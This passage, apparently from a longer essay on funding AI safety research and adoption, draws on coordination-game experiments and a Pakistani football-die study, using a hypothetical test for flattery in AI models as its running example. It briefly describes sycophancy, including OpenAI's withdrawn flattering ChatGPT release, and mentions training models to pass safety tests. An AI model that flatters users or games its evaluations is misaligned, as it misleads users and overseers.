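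### When nobody knows where the threshold is

The main reply to the problem of lumps is that donors rarely know where the threshold lies, so each unit of effort has some chance of crossing it. A donor can multiply that chance by the size of the benefit to get an expected return. Expected returns can be smooth even though actual returns jump. *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* (Broi 2019) accepts this point while criticising effective altruists on other grounds, and adds that expected returns will diminish if each further unit is less likely than the last to trigger the change.

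Suppose a campaign could persuade a company to let an existing flattery test block its releases. Success is worth 500, and the campaigning needed is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 100. Before the campaign starts, each unit has a 1 in 100 chance of being decisive, so it is worth 5. If the best alternative yields 4 per unit, there is no trap, because even a donor with a single unit should give it to the campaign.

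The reply still doesn't show that myopic marginalism is sound. If the campaigners have spent 40 units without success, the threshold must be one of the 60 remaining numbers. The next unit then has a 1 in 60 chance of being decisive and is worth about 8.3, more than the first unit was, but an evaluator who extrapolated from past returns would value it at zero.

The smooth result also depends on beliefs being even. A donor might have good reason to think the company will ignore all but a very large campaign. The table shows the value of each unit, as judged before the campaign starts, under three sets of beliefs.

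| Belief about the threshold | Each of the first 80 units | Each of the last 20 units | All 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 1 to 100 | 5 | 5 | 500 |
| Equally likely anywhere from 81 to 100 | 0 | 25 | 500 |
| 10% chance of 1 to 80, 90% chance of 81 to 100, even within each range | 0.625 | 22.5 | 500 |

The full campaign is worth 500 in every row, compared with 400 for the alternative. In the second row, though, the campaign beats the alternative only if the donor commits at least 96 units. The third row adds a 10% chance of an easier win, which lowers this threshold only to 95. In both cases, as with the earlier trap near zero, small donors acting alone would be right to stay away, but a donor who could afford the whole campaign would be wrong to.

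### T-shirts, chickens and safe states

Philosophers have argued over this calculation for more than four decades, mostly about whether one person's vote or purchase can matter. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018) quotes Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan defending versions of the expected-value reply. Norcross imagines that the American chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and then raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so each can expect to spare 25 birds a year, the number an average person eats in his example.

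Budolfson objects that 1 in 10,000 is the right probability only for someone who knows nothing else. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A buyer who reasoned like Norcross would see a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts, or one extra shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales record should think that sales of exactly 18,001 this month are much less likely than that, so the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero. Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes into dog food. These buffers needn't be large, as long as they are reliable.

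In *Consequentialism and Collective Action* (2020), Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds without removing them. Richard's customer knows where the threshold is and roughly how many shirts other people will buy. Someone buying a chicken knows neither, and Hedden doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds even roughly. A buyer who knows only that buffers exist can infer little about how far away the next threshold is. In *Counting Your Chickens* (2022), Isaacs, Lerner and Russell defend the same conclusion from production data. They argue that the data show many purchases together have an appreciable expected effect, so a single purchase must ordinarily have one too.

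Hedden allows that evidence can defeat the reply. Voters can learn from polls roughly how far they are from a tie, and *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* gives the example of a safe American state where one candidate has well over a 99% chance of winning. Hedden also notes that thresholds and demand could be linked. For example, Richard might choose his print runs so that sales never come near the point where he would have to print more.

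An AI company could resemble either the chicken market or Richard. Outsiders usually know little about how much persuasion its executives need, which is a reason to consider a wide range of amounts about equally likely. But one company can plan ahead in a way that thousands of independent farmers can't. If it schedules its releases to withstand the criticism it expects, slightly more criticism will probably change nothing.

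*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a philosophy blog post, points out that a buffer large enough to stop one contributor from making a difference may also stop a whole group. If all the money that funders could realistically raise would fall short of the threshold, they are right not to fund the project, individually or together. A trap exists only if a realistic joint budget could reach a threshold that one small grant can't.

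The expected-value reply has a further limit that matters more for research and adoption. It smooths out lumps, but it doesn't remove complementarity. Suppose that neither the flattery test nor the company's rule exists yet. The research needed to produce a working test is equally likely to be any whole number of units from 1 to 100. The same is true, independently, of the adoption effort needed to win the rule. The two together are worth 10,000, and either alone is worth nothing. The expected value of R units of research and A units of adoption is then

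10,000 × (R/100) × (A/100) = R × A

This is the function used earlier to illustrate a trap near zero, so a donor who is completely unsure about both thresholds can still be trapped.

### The neglectedness rule

Broi argues that effective altruists could miss large reforms because they usually assume diminishing returns. In one example, as in the earlier game between two funders, two donors would do best if both supported a reform, and they could easily agree to do so. But if they assume that the first effort in any area does the most good, they may never consider what they could achieve together or see any point in saving up for something large. Broi admits that it is hard to find real reforms that uncontroversially have increasing returns.

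Writers on the Effective Altruism Forum have made a similar case against the neglectedness rule. Donny Feng argues that returns usually follow an S-shaped curve. Solar power attracts heavy investment but supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and Feng thinks it is just entering the steep part of the curve, where each new investment makes others more useful. A donor who avoided solar because it looked crowded could miss these rising returns. The example is suggestive, but falling costs don't by themselves show that an extra dollar does more for solar than for geothermal power, which gets far less funding.

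Other critics on the forum point out that charities lack a pressure that businesses face. A firm with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until its returns stop increasing. A charity in the same position may never persuade donors to pay for the expansion. Politics can have increasing returns as well, because a bill with 49% of the votes achieves no more than a bill with 10%.

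The rule can fail even when returns diminish. If all donors were well informed and had the same values, they would move money between causes until every funded cause offered the same marginal value. The causes with no money would then be the ones not worth funding. Defenders reply that effective altruists are few and have studied only a small number of causes, so a cause may be neglected just because nobody has studied it.

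In the comments, defenders also gave more general reasons to expect diminishing returns. Research problems vary enormously in difficulty, and people tend to solve the easier ones first. Researchers who study innovation have found that sustaining the same percentage rate of progress takes more and more researchers. A critic answered that percentages may be the wrong measure. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, but the chips have about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher now adds far more of them. Which measure is right depends on what people value, and safety research has no agreed unit comparable to a transistor.

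For politics, the defenders cited work on lobbying and campaign spending. The critic replied that the lobbying study found more influence on issues that the public ignores. That finding compares different issues, so it does not show whether the second dollar spent on one issue does less than the first.

Their strongest argument concerns large-scale philanthropy. Someone might be able to save a few lives for $100 each, but nobody could spend trillions of dollars at that price, because there aren't enough people to save. Similarly, the chance of human extinction can't fall below zero. If donors take the best opportunities first, returns to a whole field will eventually diminish, even if some projects in it have increasing returns early on. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns across AI safety as a whole, but it doesn't rule out a trap in the early stages of one project.

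Part of the disagreement comes from adding unlike resources. *A formalization of negelectness and it’s implications*, another forum post, treats progress as the product of several inputs, such as talent, money and political capital. One suggestion in the wider debate was to measure a field's effective resources as the square root of funding times talent. Under that formula, quadrupling the funding doubles what one more worker adds, so someone choosing a career would be wrong to avoid a field just because it is well funded. Feng makes a similar point about AI safety, where a shortage of qualified people may hold back progress more than a shortage of money.

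The rule therefore works better for one input at a time than for a field's total resources, and it works worst when a field has no resources. Under the logarithmic returns that 80,000 Hours favours, the first dollar in an empty field is enormously valuable, but under R × A it is worthless. Oesterheld, in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017), warns more generally that curves of diminishing returns differ in scale and shape, so we can't predict the effect of the next dollar from current spending alone.

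### One project or two

If a flattery test would be useful with the adoption work companies and campaigners are already doing, a funder can judge it separately and should credit it with everything it adds, even though other people's work is also necessary. If the test would be useful only with a second grant for adoption, the funder should add the costs of both grants and count the benefit once. Otherwise, a research officer and an adoption officer could each claim the whole benefit, making it look twice as large as it is.

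Budolfson and Spears, in a 2019 chapter on what they call the "hidden zero problem", suggest a way to find such dependencies. They write the good done by a donation as the product of the good done per unit of a charity's activity, the activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar donated. Even if the first two are very high, the donation does no good if the third is zero, as could happen if a large backer cut its own grant by the same amount. A research charity may have another zero if publishing a good test doesn't change a release. When a second grant could make the test affect releases, the two grants belong in one proposal.

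Early successes can also make later ones harder. Broi discusses the worry that when charities provide services to the poor, the people most likely to lobby the government turn to the charities instead, and the pressure for reform weakens. Similarly, a company that publishes its flattery scores might look responsible enough to escape demands for a committee with the power to stop a release. Research would then make adoption effort less effective, and a joint plan might fund the committee first.

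Côté and Steuwer conclude that donors can't reliably rank charities with lumpy benefits against those with steady ones, and that donors may permissibly support either. They suggest looking for groups that are well organised, open about their work and good at meeting their own goals. A funder of safety tests can sometimes do better, because the people who decide whether to use a test are few and easy to identify. The funder can ask a company's executives what score would make them delay a release, and can make the research grant depend on a written answer, whereas no one could ask a whole society how many families would have to abandon a norm before the rest followed.

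## Laboratory games in which the lowest effort decides

A funder can ask a company what it would do with a safety test, but people who must act at the same time without talking can only guess what the others will do. Economists study such guesses with the minimum-effort game, in which each member of a group privately chooses how much effort to make and pays for it, and the lowest effort in the group determines everyone's reward. The game uses the same function as before, V = min(R, A), but separate people choose the amounts and each bears the cost of their own choice.

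Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known version, and Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, describes it in detail. Each player chooses a whole number from 1 to 7. In dollars, player i earns

πᵢ = 0.20 × min(e₁, …, eₙ) − 0.10 × eᵢ + 0.60

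where eᵢ is that player's effort and n is the number of players. If everyone chooses 7, each earns $1.30 a round, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 earns only $0.10.

Any effort level is stable if everyone chooses it, because no player gains by changing alone. If everyone is at 4, a player who moves up to 5 pays 10 cents more for nothing, because the lowest effort is still 4. A player who moves down to 3 saves 10 cents but lowers the minimum and so loses 20 cents of reward. The same amounts apply at every other level. All the players would like the group to be at 7, so their only problem is that they don't know what the others will choose.

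### Large groups fall to the bottom

Students at Texas A&M University played ten rounds in groups of 14 to 16, and the experimenters announced the lowest choice after each round. A student could earn about $6 to $35 over a typical two-hour session. Choices varied widely at first, but from the fourth round on, the minimum was 1 in all seven sessions. In the tenth round, 72% of the students chose 1.

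The players understood the game. When the experimenters made effort free, 84% chose 7, the highest effort, immediately, and 96% were choosing it by the fifth round. The experimenters then brought the cost back, and within five rounds 84% were choosing 1, even though the groups had just worked together at the highest effort.

Pairs did much better with the same payoffs. Of 14 pairs in which the same two students kept playing together, 12 reached 7. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend, so part of the pairs' success came from having a regular partner. *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (Weber, 2006) lists the lowest choice in the fifth round from this and several similar experiments.

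| Players in group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

Group size matters so much because a single low choice can make high effort a losing one. Suppose a player is deciding between 7 and 1 and expects each of the others to choose one of the two. Choosing 7 earns 60 cents more than choosing 1 if all the others choose 7, and 60 cents less if any of them chooses 1. So 7 has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all the others choose it is above one half. In a pair, this means the partner has to be more than 50% likely to choose 7, while in a group of 15 each of the others has to be about 95% likely to, if they decide independently.

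The cost of effort also matters. *The Focal Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2023) recounts an experiment by Goeree and Holt in which two players chose efforts between 110 and 170. When a unit of effort cost a tenth of what a unit of the minimum was worth, players coordinated well at 170. When it cost nine tenths, they chose 110 about half the time. In both versions, any effort level was stable if both players chose it, so knowing which outcomes were stable would not have predicted the difference. By analogy, cutting a safety method's alignment tax might help companies adopt it together, even if each was already willing to adopt it when sure that the others would.

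### The highest and lowest stable outcomes

The minimum-effort game is an extreme example of a game with strategic complements, in which each player wants to do more when the others do more. Milgrom and Roberts trace the theory of such games to unpublished work by Donald Topkis and Arthur Veinott in the 1960s. One of the theory's main results is that these games have a highest and a lowest stable outcome, though the two may be the same.

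One can find the highest stable outcome by starting everyone at maximum effort and letting each player switch to the best reply to the others' efforts, taking the higher one if two are equally good. From the maximum, efforts can only fall or stay the same, and when some fall, the others' best replies fall or stay the same too, so no one's effort ever rises. With a limited number of effort levels, the process has to stop, and it stops at a stable outcome. Efforts never fall below their levels in any stable outcome, so no stable outcome is higher than this one. Starting everyone at the minimum and working upwards finds the lowest.

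If each player also gains from the others' effort, the highest stable outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other stable one. Let a player's effort be H in the highest stable outcome and L in another, and let the other players' efforts be H′ and L′. Then

u(H, H′) ≥ u(L, H′) ≥ u(L, L′)

where u is the player's payoff. The first step holds because H is the player's best reply to H′, and the second because the others do more at H′ than at L′.

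The result compares only stable outcomes, so the players might all do still better at some higher level that none of them would stick to. It also does not mean that they will find the highest outcome, as the Texas students show. The second step fails if one player loses from another's effort. For example, a company might find a release committee more useful once a good flattery test exists, but still prefer that nobody had published the test because its own model scores badly. Research and adoption would then be complements, but the company would not necessarily want the outcome with more of both.

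### Paying a group to try again

Once a group has settled at the bottom, anyone who tries harder alone loses money. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether a bigger reward could get groups out. Students in Barcelona and Cleveland played thirty rounds in fixed "firms" of four, each choosing an effort of 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. A player's pay, at 500 units to the dollar or euro, was

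200 − 5 × own effort + B × lowest effort

The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds, so low that 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum effort of zero in round ten. The experimenters then raised it to 8, 10 or 14 for most firms and left it at 6 for a control group.

Brandts (2009), in *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*, explains how discouraging the first stage was. A player who went from 0 to 10 lost 50 if anyone else stayed at 0 and gained only 10 if everyone followed, so the move paid only for someone at least 94% sure of each of the other three. At a bonus of 14 the possible gain was 90, and the required confidence fell to 71%. (Brandts gives 76%, but the payoffs imply 71%.)

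Thirty-eight of the firms with a minimum of zero received a raise. Ten rounds later, all four players in 15 of these firms were choosing 40, while 11 firms still had a minimum of zero. The control group had the same pause and announcement, but its minimum hardly moved, so a fresh start alone was not enough to raise it.

Larger raises did no better than small ones. At a bonus of 14, 7 of the 24 firms that had been at zero got everyone to 40, compared with 8 of 14 at the two lower rates. These numbers are small, but Brandts and Cooper (2006) report the same conclusion. They think the raise worked mainly as a signal of when to move. If players had simply been weighing risk against reward, the largest bonus should have worked best. The firms that recovered tended to be those where several players immediately jumped at least two levels.

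The improvement partly survived the loss of the bonus. In ten firms the experimenters raised the rate to 14 and then returned it to 6. Eight had a minimum above zero when the cut came. Four kept or regained that minimum, and four fell to a lower one. A temporary subsidy for running flattery tests could therefore have some lasting effect, provided companies gain from the tests once everyone uses them. But these players could see all four efforts after each round, and Brandts and Cooper report that a raise was much less likely to rescue the firm when players saw only the minimum. Companies are often in that position, since none can easily see whether a rival's managers read their test results.

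### Growing a group from two

Weber asked why large organisations coordinate at all if large laboratory groups can't. One possible answer is that few of these organisations start large. He assembled students in groups of twelve. In five groups, all twelve played from the start, and the minimum effort fell to 1 in every group. In twelve other sessions, only two students played at first, and the rest joined on a schedule that everyone knew, nearly always one at a time.

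In nine of these sessions, the newcomers had seen every earlier result. Three of the nine groups reached twelve players with a minimum of 7 and held it there for at least two rounds. Two more held a minimum of 3 or above for at least two rounds, and the other four ended at 1. In the remaining three sessions, newcomers came from another room and knew nothing of the group's past, and the minimum was 1 by the time the group had eight members.

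Slow growth helped only when newcomers knew the group's record, and even then it failed nearly half the time. The evidence is also thin, because the difference between the informed groups and those that started at twelve is only weakly significant (p of about 0.1) if each session, rather than each student, counts as one observation. In a follow-up, Weber let four students act as managers and decide how fast to grow. All four grew their groups too quickly, and the minimum fell. Two then started again more slowly and finished with twelve players at 6 and 7.

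A research group that wants several companies to act on its flattery test could copy this by starting with one team that already does and showing that team's record to each company that joins. Weber offers no way to raise effort in a large group that is already stuck at a low level.

### Talk

Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, let players announce their intentions. Before each of eight rounds, all nine members of a group sent a number from 1 to 7, and everyone saw how many had sent each number. The announcements weren't binding, but they helped groups coordinate on the best outcome, which the Texas students had failed to do with the same payoffs. But Weber cites other experiments in which large groups struggled even when they could communicate.

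Players have good reason to distrust such messages. A player never loses from the others' effort, so even one who plans to choose 1 has no reason to discourage them from choosing 7. Blume and Ortmann discuss the game theorist Robert Aumann's objection that the speaker would have said the same thing anyway. The same objection applies to a company that promises to take flattery scores seriously, because the promise is good publicity whatever the company intends.

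Players do better when they have reason to believe one another. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players of a related game to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth before they exchanged messages. Coordination rose by nearly 50 percent, and messages became more truthful. Players can also coordinate without talking if they can see what others do. Deck and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game*, found that almost all groups reached the best outcome when players could watch everyone's choices in real time. When players could see only their immediate neighbours, they did no better than groups that saw nothing.

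### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge commits someone to act if others do. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2025), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, analyse pledges that players can't break, for example because a program on a blockchain holds their money and pays it out by fixed rules. In a minimum-effort game, they recommend that each player pledge to match the lowest effort among the others. With Van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, someone who makes this pledge always earns at least 70 cents, because their effort is never above the minimum. If one player insists on an effort of 1, the rest drop to 1 without first losing money at an effort of 7.

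Matching pledges still don't determine the group's effort level. If everyone promises to match the others, a common level of 1 satisfies the pledges, and so does a common level of 7. Gudmundsson and Hougaard assume that players judge a set of pledges by the outcome they like best. In practice, whoever administers the pledges would need a rule for choosing the highest level that satisfies them all.

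Pledges can also help where interests partly conflict. In a public-good game, each contribution benefits everyone but costs the contributor more than it returns, so each player would like the others to contribute. Gudmundsson and Hougaard propose that players pledge to match the average contribution of the others, rounded down. If one player then refuses to contribute, the average that each of the rest must match falls, and they can all keep their pledges only by contributing nothing, so the player who refused can't free-ride.

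Two experiments test a simpler device, in which players commit step by step and can see others' commitments before adding to their own. Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues (2001), in *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game*, reasoned that small steps protect people from giving more than the rest of their group, and found some support for this. Avoyan and Ramos (2023), in *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, let players of the minimum-effort game talk while gradually binding themselves to what they said. These players earned significantly more than those who could only talk.

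For AI safety, money is the easiest thing to pledge in this way. A funder can put a research grant in escrow until a company sets up a release committee. The company's pledge is harder to enforce, because no program can hold back a model for the company.

### When the players want different things

The laboratory players all had the same role and payoffs, and knew this, whereas researchers, companies and regulators want different things. Suppose that each step towards letting the flattery test block a release costs a company 5 in lost sales and earns it 2 in reputation. The company will take as few steps as it can, whatever anyone else does. If the lowest effort decides the result, everyone else does best by matching the company, and the only stable outcome is for all of them to make the minimum effort.

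The company isn't waiting for anyone, though from outside this looks exactly like a coordination failure, with a good test that nobody uses. Talking to the company, showing it another company's record or offering to match its effort would not change its decision, but a subsidy of more than 3 per step would. One can distinguish this case from a coordination failure by asking whether the company would act on the test if it were certain that the test worked and that everyone else would do their part. Employees of the same company may give different answers.

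Competition between companies can produce either problem. Several companies might be willing to delay a flattering model if the others did too. If each would keep waiting as long as its rivals waited, they only need to trust one another, and a credible promise may be enough. But if each would rather release first while its rivals waited, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforceable pledge.

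The minimum rule is also harsher than most situations it might represent. If one company refuses to test its model, users of another company's tested model are still protected. In a separate experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues paid groups of nine according to the median effort, so one person's low effort could not hold back the whole group. Crawford reports that these groups settled at their initial median. An industry norm about testing may behave more like this, in which case the first few years would matter a great deal. The minimum rule fits a single release better, because a good test achieves little if the engineers don't run it or the committee ignores it.

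Another difference is that laboratory players choose simultaneously, while a company can examine a finished test before deciding whether to use it. If the company would want a working test, and the researchers know this, they can safely build it first. Doubt about the company's goals, or about whether the test will work, is more likely to hold them back than the mutual guessing that made coordination fail in the large groups. The experiments are therefore better evidence about companies deciding simultaneously whether to hold back their models than about researchers waiting for companies.

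## A better cutting tool that Pakistani factories did not use

A company may also leave a beneficial method unused because the people inside it want different things. A new tool can raise a factory owner's profit while lowering the pay of the worker who has to use it. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, came across this problem by accident among the football makers of Sialkot, Pakistan, who produce about 30 million balls a year. They then ran a second experiment to test whether this was why their invention had not spread.

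### A die that wasted less

Most footballs have 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. A cutter places a metal die on a sheet of artificial leather, brings a hydraulic press down on it, slides the sheet along and repeats. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so a good cutter wastes only about 8% of a sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, so even experienced cutters waste 20 to 24%.

The researchers wanted to study how a new technology spreads from firm to firm, so they needed one. They offered a consultant $4,125 to invent it, but he found no improvement. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory cutting pentagons in an unfamiliar pattern. Verhoogen and an architect, Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die that cut the same pattern. The team later learned that mathematicians had described the pattern in 1990, and that it is the densest known way to pack regular pentagons.

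The old die produced about 250 pentagons per sheet and the new one about 272. At the median firm this lowered the cost of material for pentagons by 6.76%. Pentagons take up about a third of the material, and material is a little under half the cost of a ball, so total costs fell by about 1%. The new die is slower to use, but cutters' wages are a small part of costs. Even if cutting pentagons took twice as long and the firm paid for all the extra time, the saving would still be about 0.8%. Profit margins averaged about 8%, so even a saving of this size was worth having. The median firm could save about $413 a month and recover the cost of switching, including the price of the die, in 43 days.

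In May 2012 the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, along with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. In the demonstrations, every cutter cut 272 pentagons from a sheet by the third attempt. The researchers gave 18 other firms $300 in cash, the price of the die, and gave 79 firms nothing. They expected the 35 firms to start using the die quickly, but after 15 months only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it, which was the study's threshold for adoption.

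One firm that had received nothing also adopted the die and bought 32. It was one of the largest in Sialkot and paid its cutters a monthly salary with a performance bonus, while more than 90% of the firms paid a fixed sum per ball.

### Why cutters advised against it

When the researchers asked firms why they weren't using the die, 10 of the 18 that answered gave their cutters' unwillingness as the main reason. The cutters had reason to be unwilling, because in later tests they took about 27% longer to cut a sheet of pentagons with the new die. If pentagons take a third of cutting time, as Atkin and colleagues assume, each ball takes about 9% longer to cut, and a cutter on a fixed rate per ball earns about 8% less per hour. Cutters made about $150 a month, according to *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary of the study by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised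 trials. They would lose about $12 a month, while the median firm would save about $149 a month for each cutter it employed, so the owner could easily have made up the difference. But cutters didn't know beforehand how much the die would slow them down, and they had little reason to expect a raise.

Some cutters misled their employers. One told the researchers privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra pentagons from each sheet. When the owner came in and asked the same question, the cutter answered "only 2 to 4 extra panels". The owner asked him to cut a sheet on the spot, and he cut 275 pentagons in under two and a half minutes. The firm later adopted the die.

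Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to cutters, who had an obvious interest in the answer. In the model, a new tool may be slower and save no material, faster at the same material cost, or, like the new die, slower but worthwhile because of the material it saves. Owners and cutters agree about the first two kinds, so an owner who knows less about cutting than the cutter does will often do well to take the cutter's advice. The advice is wrong for the owner only when the tool is of the third kind.

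An owner could solve the problem by promising a higher rate per ball if a new tool turned out to save material. But changing the pay contract has a cost of its own, G, and is worthwhile only if

G < ρB

where B is the gain from adopting a tool like the die and ρ is the chance, in the owner's judgement, that the tool is of that kind. A tool that saves $413 a month is worth about $5,000 in its first year. An owner who looked only a year ahead and put ρ at 2% would spend no more than about $100 on changing the contract. Real owners gave reasons along these lines. The commonest, from 6 of 18, was that workers would expect extra payments in future. In a later review of research on firms in developing countries, Verhoogen notes that a firm can miss a profitable opportunity even when everyone in it is behaving rationally.

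An earlier change in Sialkot supports the explanation. Until 1994 cutters used a die that cut one pentagon at a time. Its replacement cut two, which made cutters much faster but doesn't seem to have saved material. All 14 owners who could remember how quickly they switched had done so within six months of hearing about it, and 23 of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters. These memories were about 20 years old, but the contrast with the later tool is large.

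### A bonus worth a month's pay

In September 2013 the researchers went back to the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They randomly assigned 15 to a bonus group and 16 to a comparison group. In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die.

Owners in both groups got a reminder of the die's benefits and an offer of another demonstration. In the bonus group, the researchers also explained to the owner why cutters might be resisting, and offered one-time payments of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer. Printers also had a reason to resist, though a weaker one, because the new die changes how pairs of pentagons are joined when they reach printing. To earn the full bonus, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the new method well. For the cutter, this meant cutting 272 pentagons from one sheet in three minutes.

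Of the 13 firms in the bonus group that had not yet adopted the die, eight accepted the offer, and five of those eight adopted the die within six months. None of the 13 firms in the comparison group adopted it in that time, though one did in the following six months. Atkin and colleagues estimate that assignment to the bonus group raised a firm's probability of adoption by 32 percentage points at first and by 27 points about a year later.

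The two bonuses totaled $270, which the median firm would save in about 20 days of using the die. An owner could have paid them without outside help.

### Which kind of effort was scarce

A die that saved even more material would have made little difference to the firms that had left the first one unused. It would have been just as slow, so cutters would have had the same reason to argue against it, although a big enough saving might have persuaded a few more owners to change how they paid cutters. The bonus achieved a lot with very little money, but only because the die already existed.

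Adoption was therefore an ordinary bottleneck by this point. One more unit of the right kind of adoption effort was worth far more than it cost, so someone comparing marginal values could have found the bottleneck, but they could easily have missed it by trying the wrong kind first. The comparison group received reminders and offers of demonstrations, which are also adoption effort, and none of its firms adopted the die in the next six months. A funder who judged adoption effort by that result would have put its marginal value at about zero. Since a better die also looked useless, the funder might have concluded that firms were in a complementarity trap, or that the die wasn't worth using. In fact, a month's pay for two workers was enough to get several firms to adopt it.

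Atkin and colleagues describe the die and a pay contract that rewards its use as complements in Milgrom and Roberts's sense. No firm in the experiment got the bonus without the die, but the bonus alone would almost certainly have had no effect, because a cutter can't demonstrate a die he doesn't have. The bonus is an imperfect stand-in for a new pay contract, since it was a one-time payment from outsiders, and almost no firm changed its contract. The die was also worth something by itself, since five firms adopted it before anyone offered a bonus. If each saved the median $413 a month, their combined savings would cover the price of all 35 dies in about five months, excluding research costs. Giving away dies alone may well have been worthwhile, in which case the die and the bonus were complements but didn't form a trap.

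The missing complement to the new die was the pay contract. New technologies often spread slowly because they need other new equipment, but the die needed very little. It cut pentagons identical to the old ones, and a new design for the printing screen cost about $6, though some firms also needed a $100 die for a machine that widens the stitching holes.

More research could still have helped if it had made the die faster instead of saving more material. Cutters would have had no reason to resist a die that saved material and was as fast as the old one. Like reducing a safety method's alignment tax, this would have used research in place of adoption effort.

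### How far to trust the result

The second experiment rests on five firms. Because the sample was small, Atkin and colleagues calculated what the estimate would have been under each of the nearly 26 million ways they could have assigned the firms to the two groups. No assignment gave a larger effect over the first six months, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the early result. About 6% of the assignments gave a more extreme estimate for the later result, so the evidence for it is weaker.

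It is unlikely that the bonus worked simply as a subsidy, by covering switching costs that the researchers couldn't see, such as the owner's time. Suppose an owner thinks the die has a 50% chance of working and can borrow at 25% a year. A saving of $149 a month is then worth about $4,000 today, so if this owner turned down the free die, the hidden costs must be above $4,000. The researchers spent $320 per firm, including $50 to the owner for overheads. That would change the decision only if the hidden costs were between $4,000 and $4,320, and several firms would need to be in similarly narrow ranges. Atkin and colleagues estimate that, with this degree of doubt, a pure subsidy would have raised adoption by about 1 percentage point, compared with the observed 32. The estimate rises to 24 points if owners thought the die had only a 1% chance of working, but such strong doubt is unlikely because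 they had all seen a demonstration.

The researchers also consider whether the visit merely drew attention to the die. The comparison group got the same reminder, so a reminder alone can't explain the difference. But the bonus group also got the explanation about incentives, practice materials and a sign that the researchers were willing to put money behind their claims. The experiment can't separate the effects of these from the effect of the bonus. For example, an owner who had just heard why cutters might exaggerate the die's faults may have started to discount the cutters' advice.

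*Organizational Incentives and the Returns to Technology Adoption* (Adhvaryu, Gade and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Indian garment factories. Some factories got a system that let workers send anonymous messages to management, some got the system plus incentives for personnel managers to respond well, and some got neither. The system alone had no effect. With the incentives, productivity rose by 5%, absenteeism fell by 13% and workers' earnings rose by 3%. *Call and Response* (Adhvaryu, 2021) appears to be the registration for the same trial, and it lists 43 factories and small monthly gifts as the incentive. No factory got the incentives without the system, so some of the gain might have come from better responses to ordinary complaints.

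### When staff bear the cost of a safety test

Neither trial involved AI safety, so what follows is an analogy. Suppose executives at an AI company ask an engineer whether a university's test for flattery in AI models is any good. The engineer would have to spend two weeks getting it to work, and a bad score could delay a release that counts towards a promotion. Like the cutters, the engineer knows more about the tool than the people asking, and stands to lose if they adopt it. The engineer may report that the scores are too noisy to use, whether or not they are. More papers defending the test might not help, but running it in front of the executives on a model already known to flatter users might, especially if the engineer's team got credit for running it. In Columbia Business School's *Soccernomics Making Soccer Ball Production More Efficient*, Amit Khandelwal, one of the Sialkot researchers,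 draws the general lesson that workers may need a share of a new technology's benefits before they will tell the truth about it.

Studies of technology companies suggest that staff face such disincentives. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, interviewed 25 product managers who work with generative AI and surveyed 303 people in similar jobs. Product managers took low-effort steps on their own initiative, such as reviewing work with their team, but audits and delayed launches required incentives from the organisation. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies and found that companies increasingly use toolkits and guidelines, while organisational support remains uneven. Only two of those studies were controlled experiments, so there is little direct evidence of what a bonus like the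 one in Sialkot would do in an AI company.

Such a bonus would also be harder to design. *When Less Is More* (2026), a study of incentives for employees to use an AI assistant, found that employees substantially gamed the usage measure. The Sialkot researchers avoided this by paying for a skill that the owner could watch and count. If a company paid teams for each flattery test they ran, they might run many tests on models it never meant to release. If it paid for good scores, they might train models to pass the tests.

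The two cases differ most in who benefits. Sialkot's owners stood to profit from the die, so they had reason to adopt it once cutters had a reason to be honest about it. Much of the benefit of a flattery test goes to users, and a company under pressure to release may lose money by acting on the results. If so, matching the engineer's interests to the company's would give the engineer a reason to ignore the test too.

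## Flattery tests and classifiers at OpenAI

The flattery test in the earlier examples is imaginary, but researchers had published real ones years before April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful.

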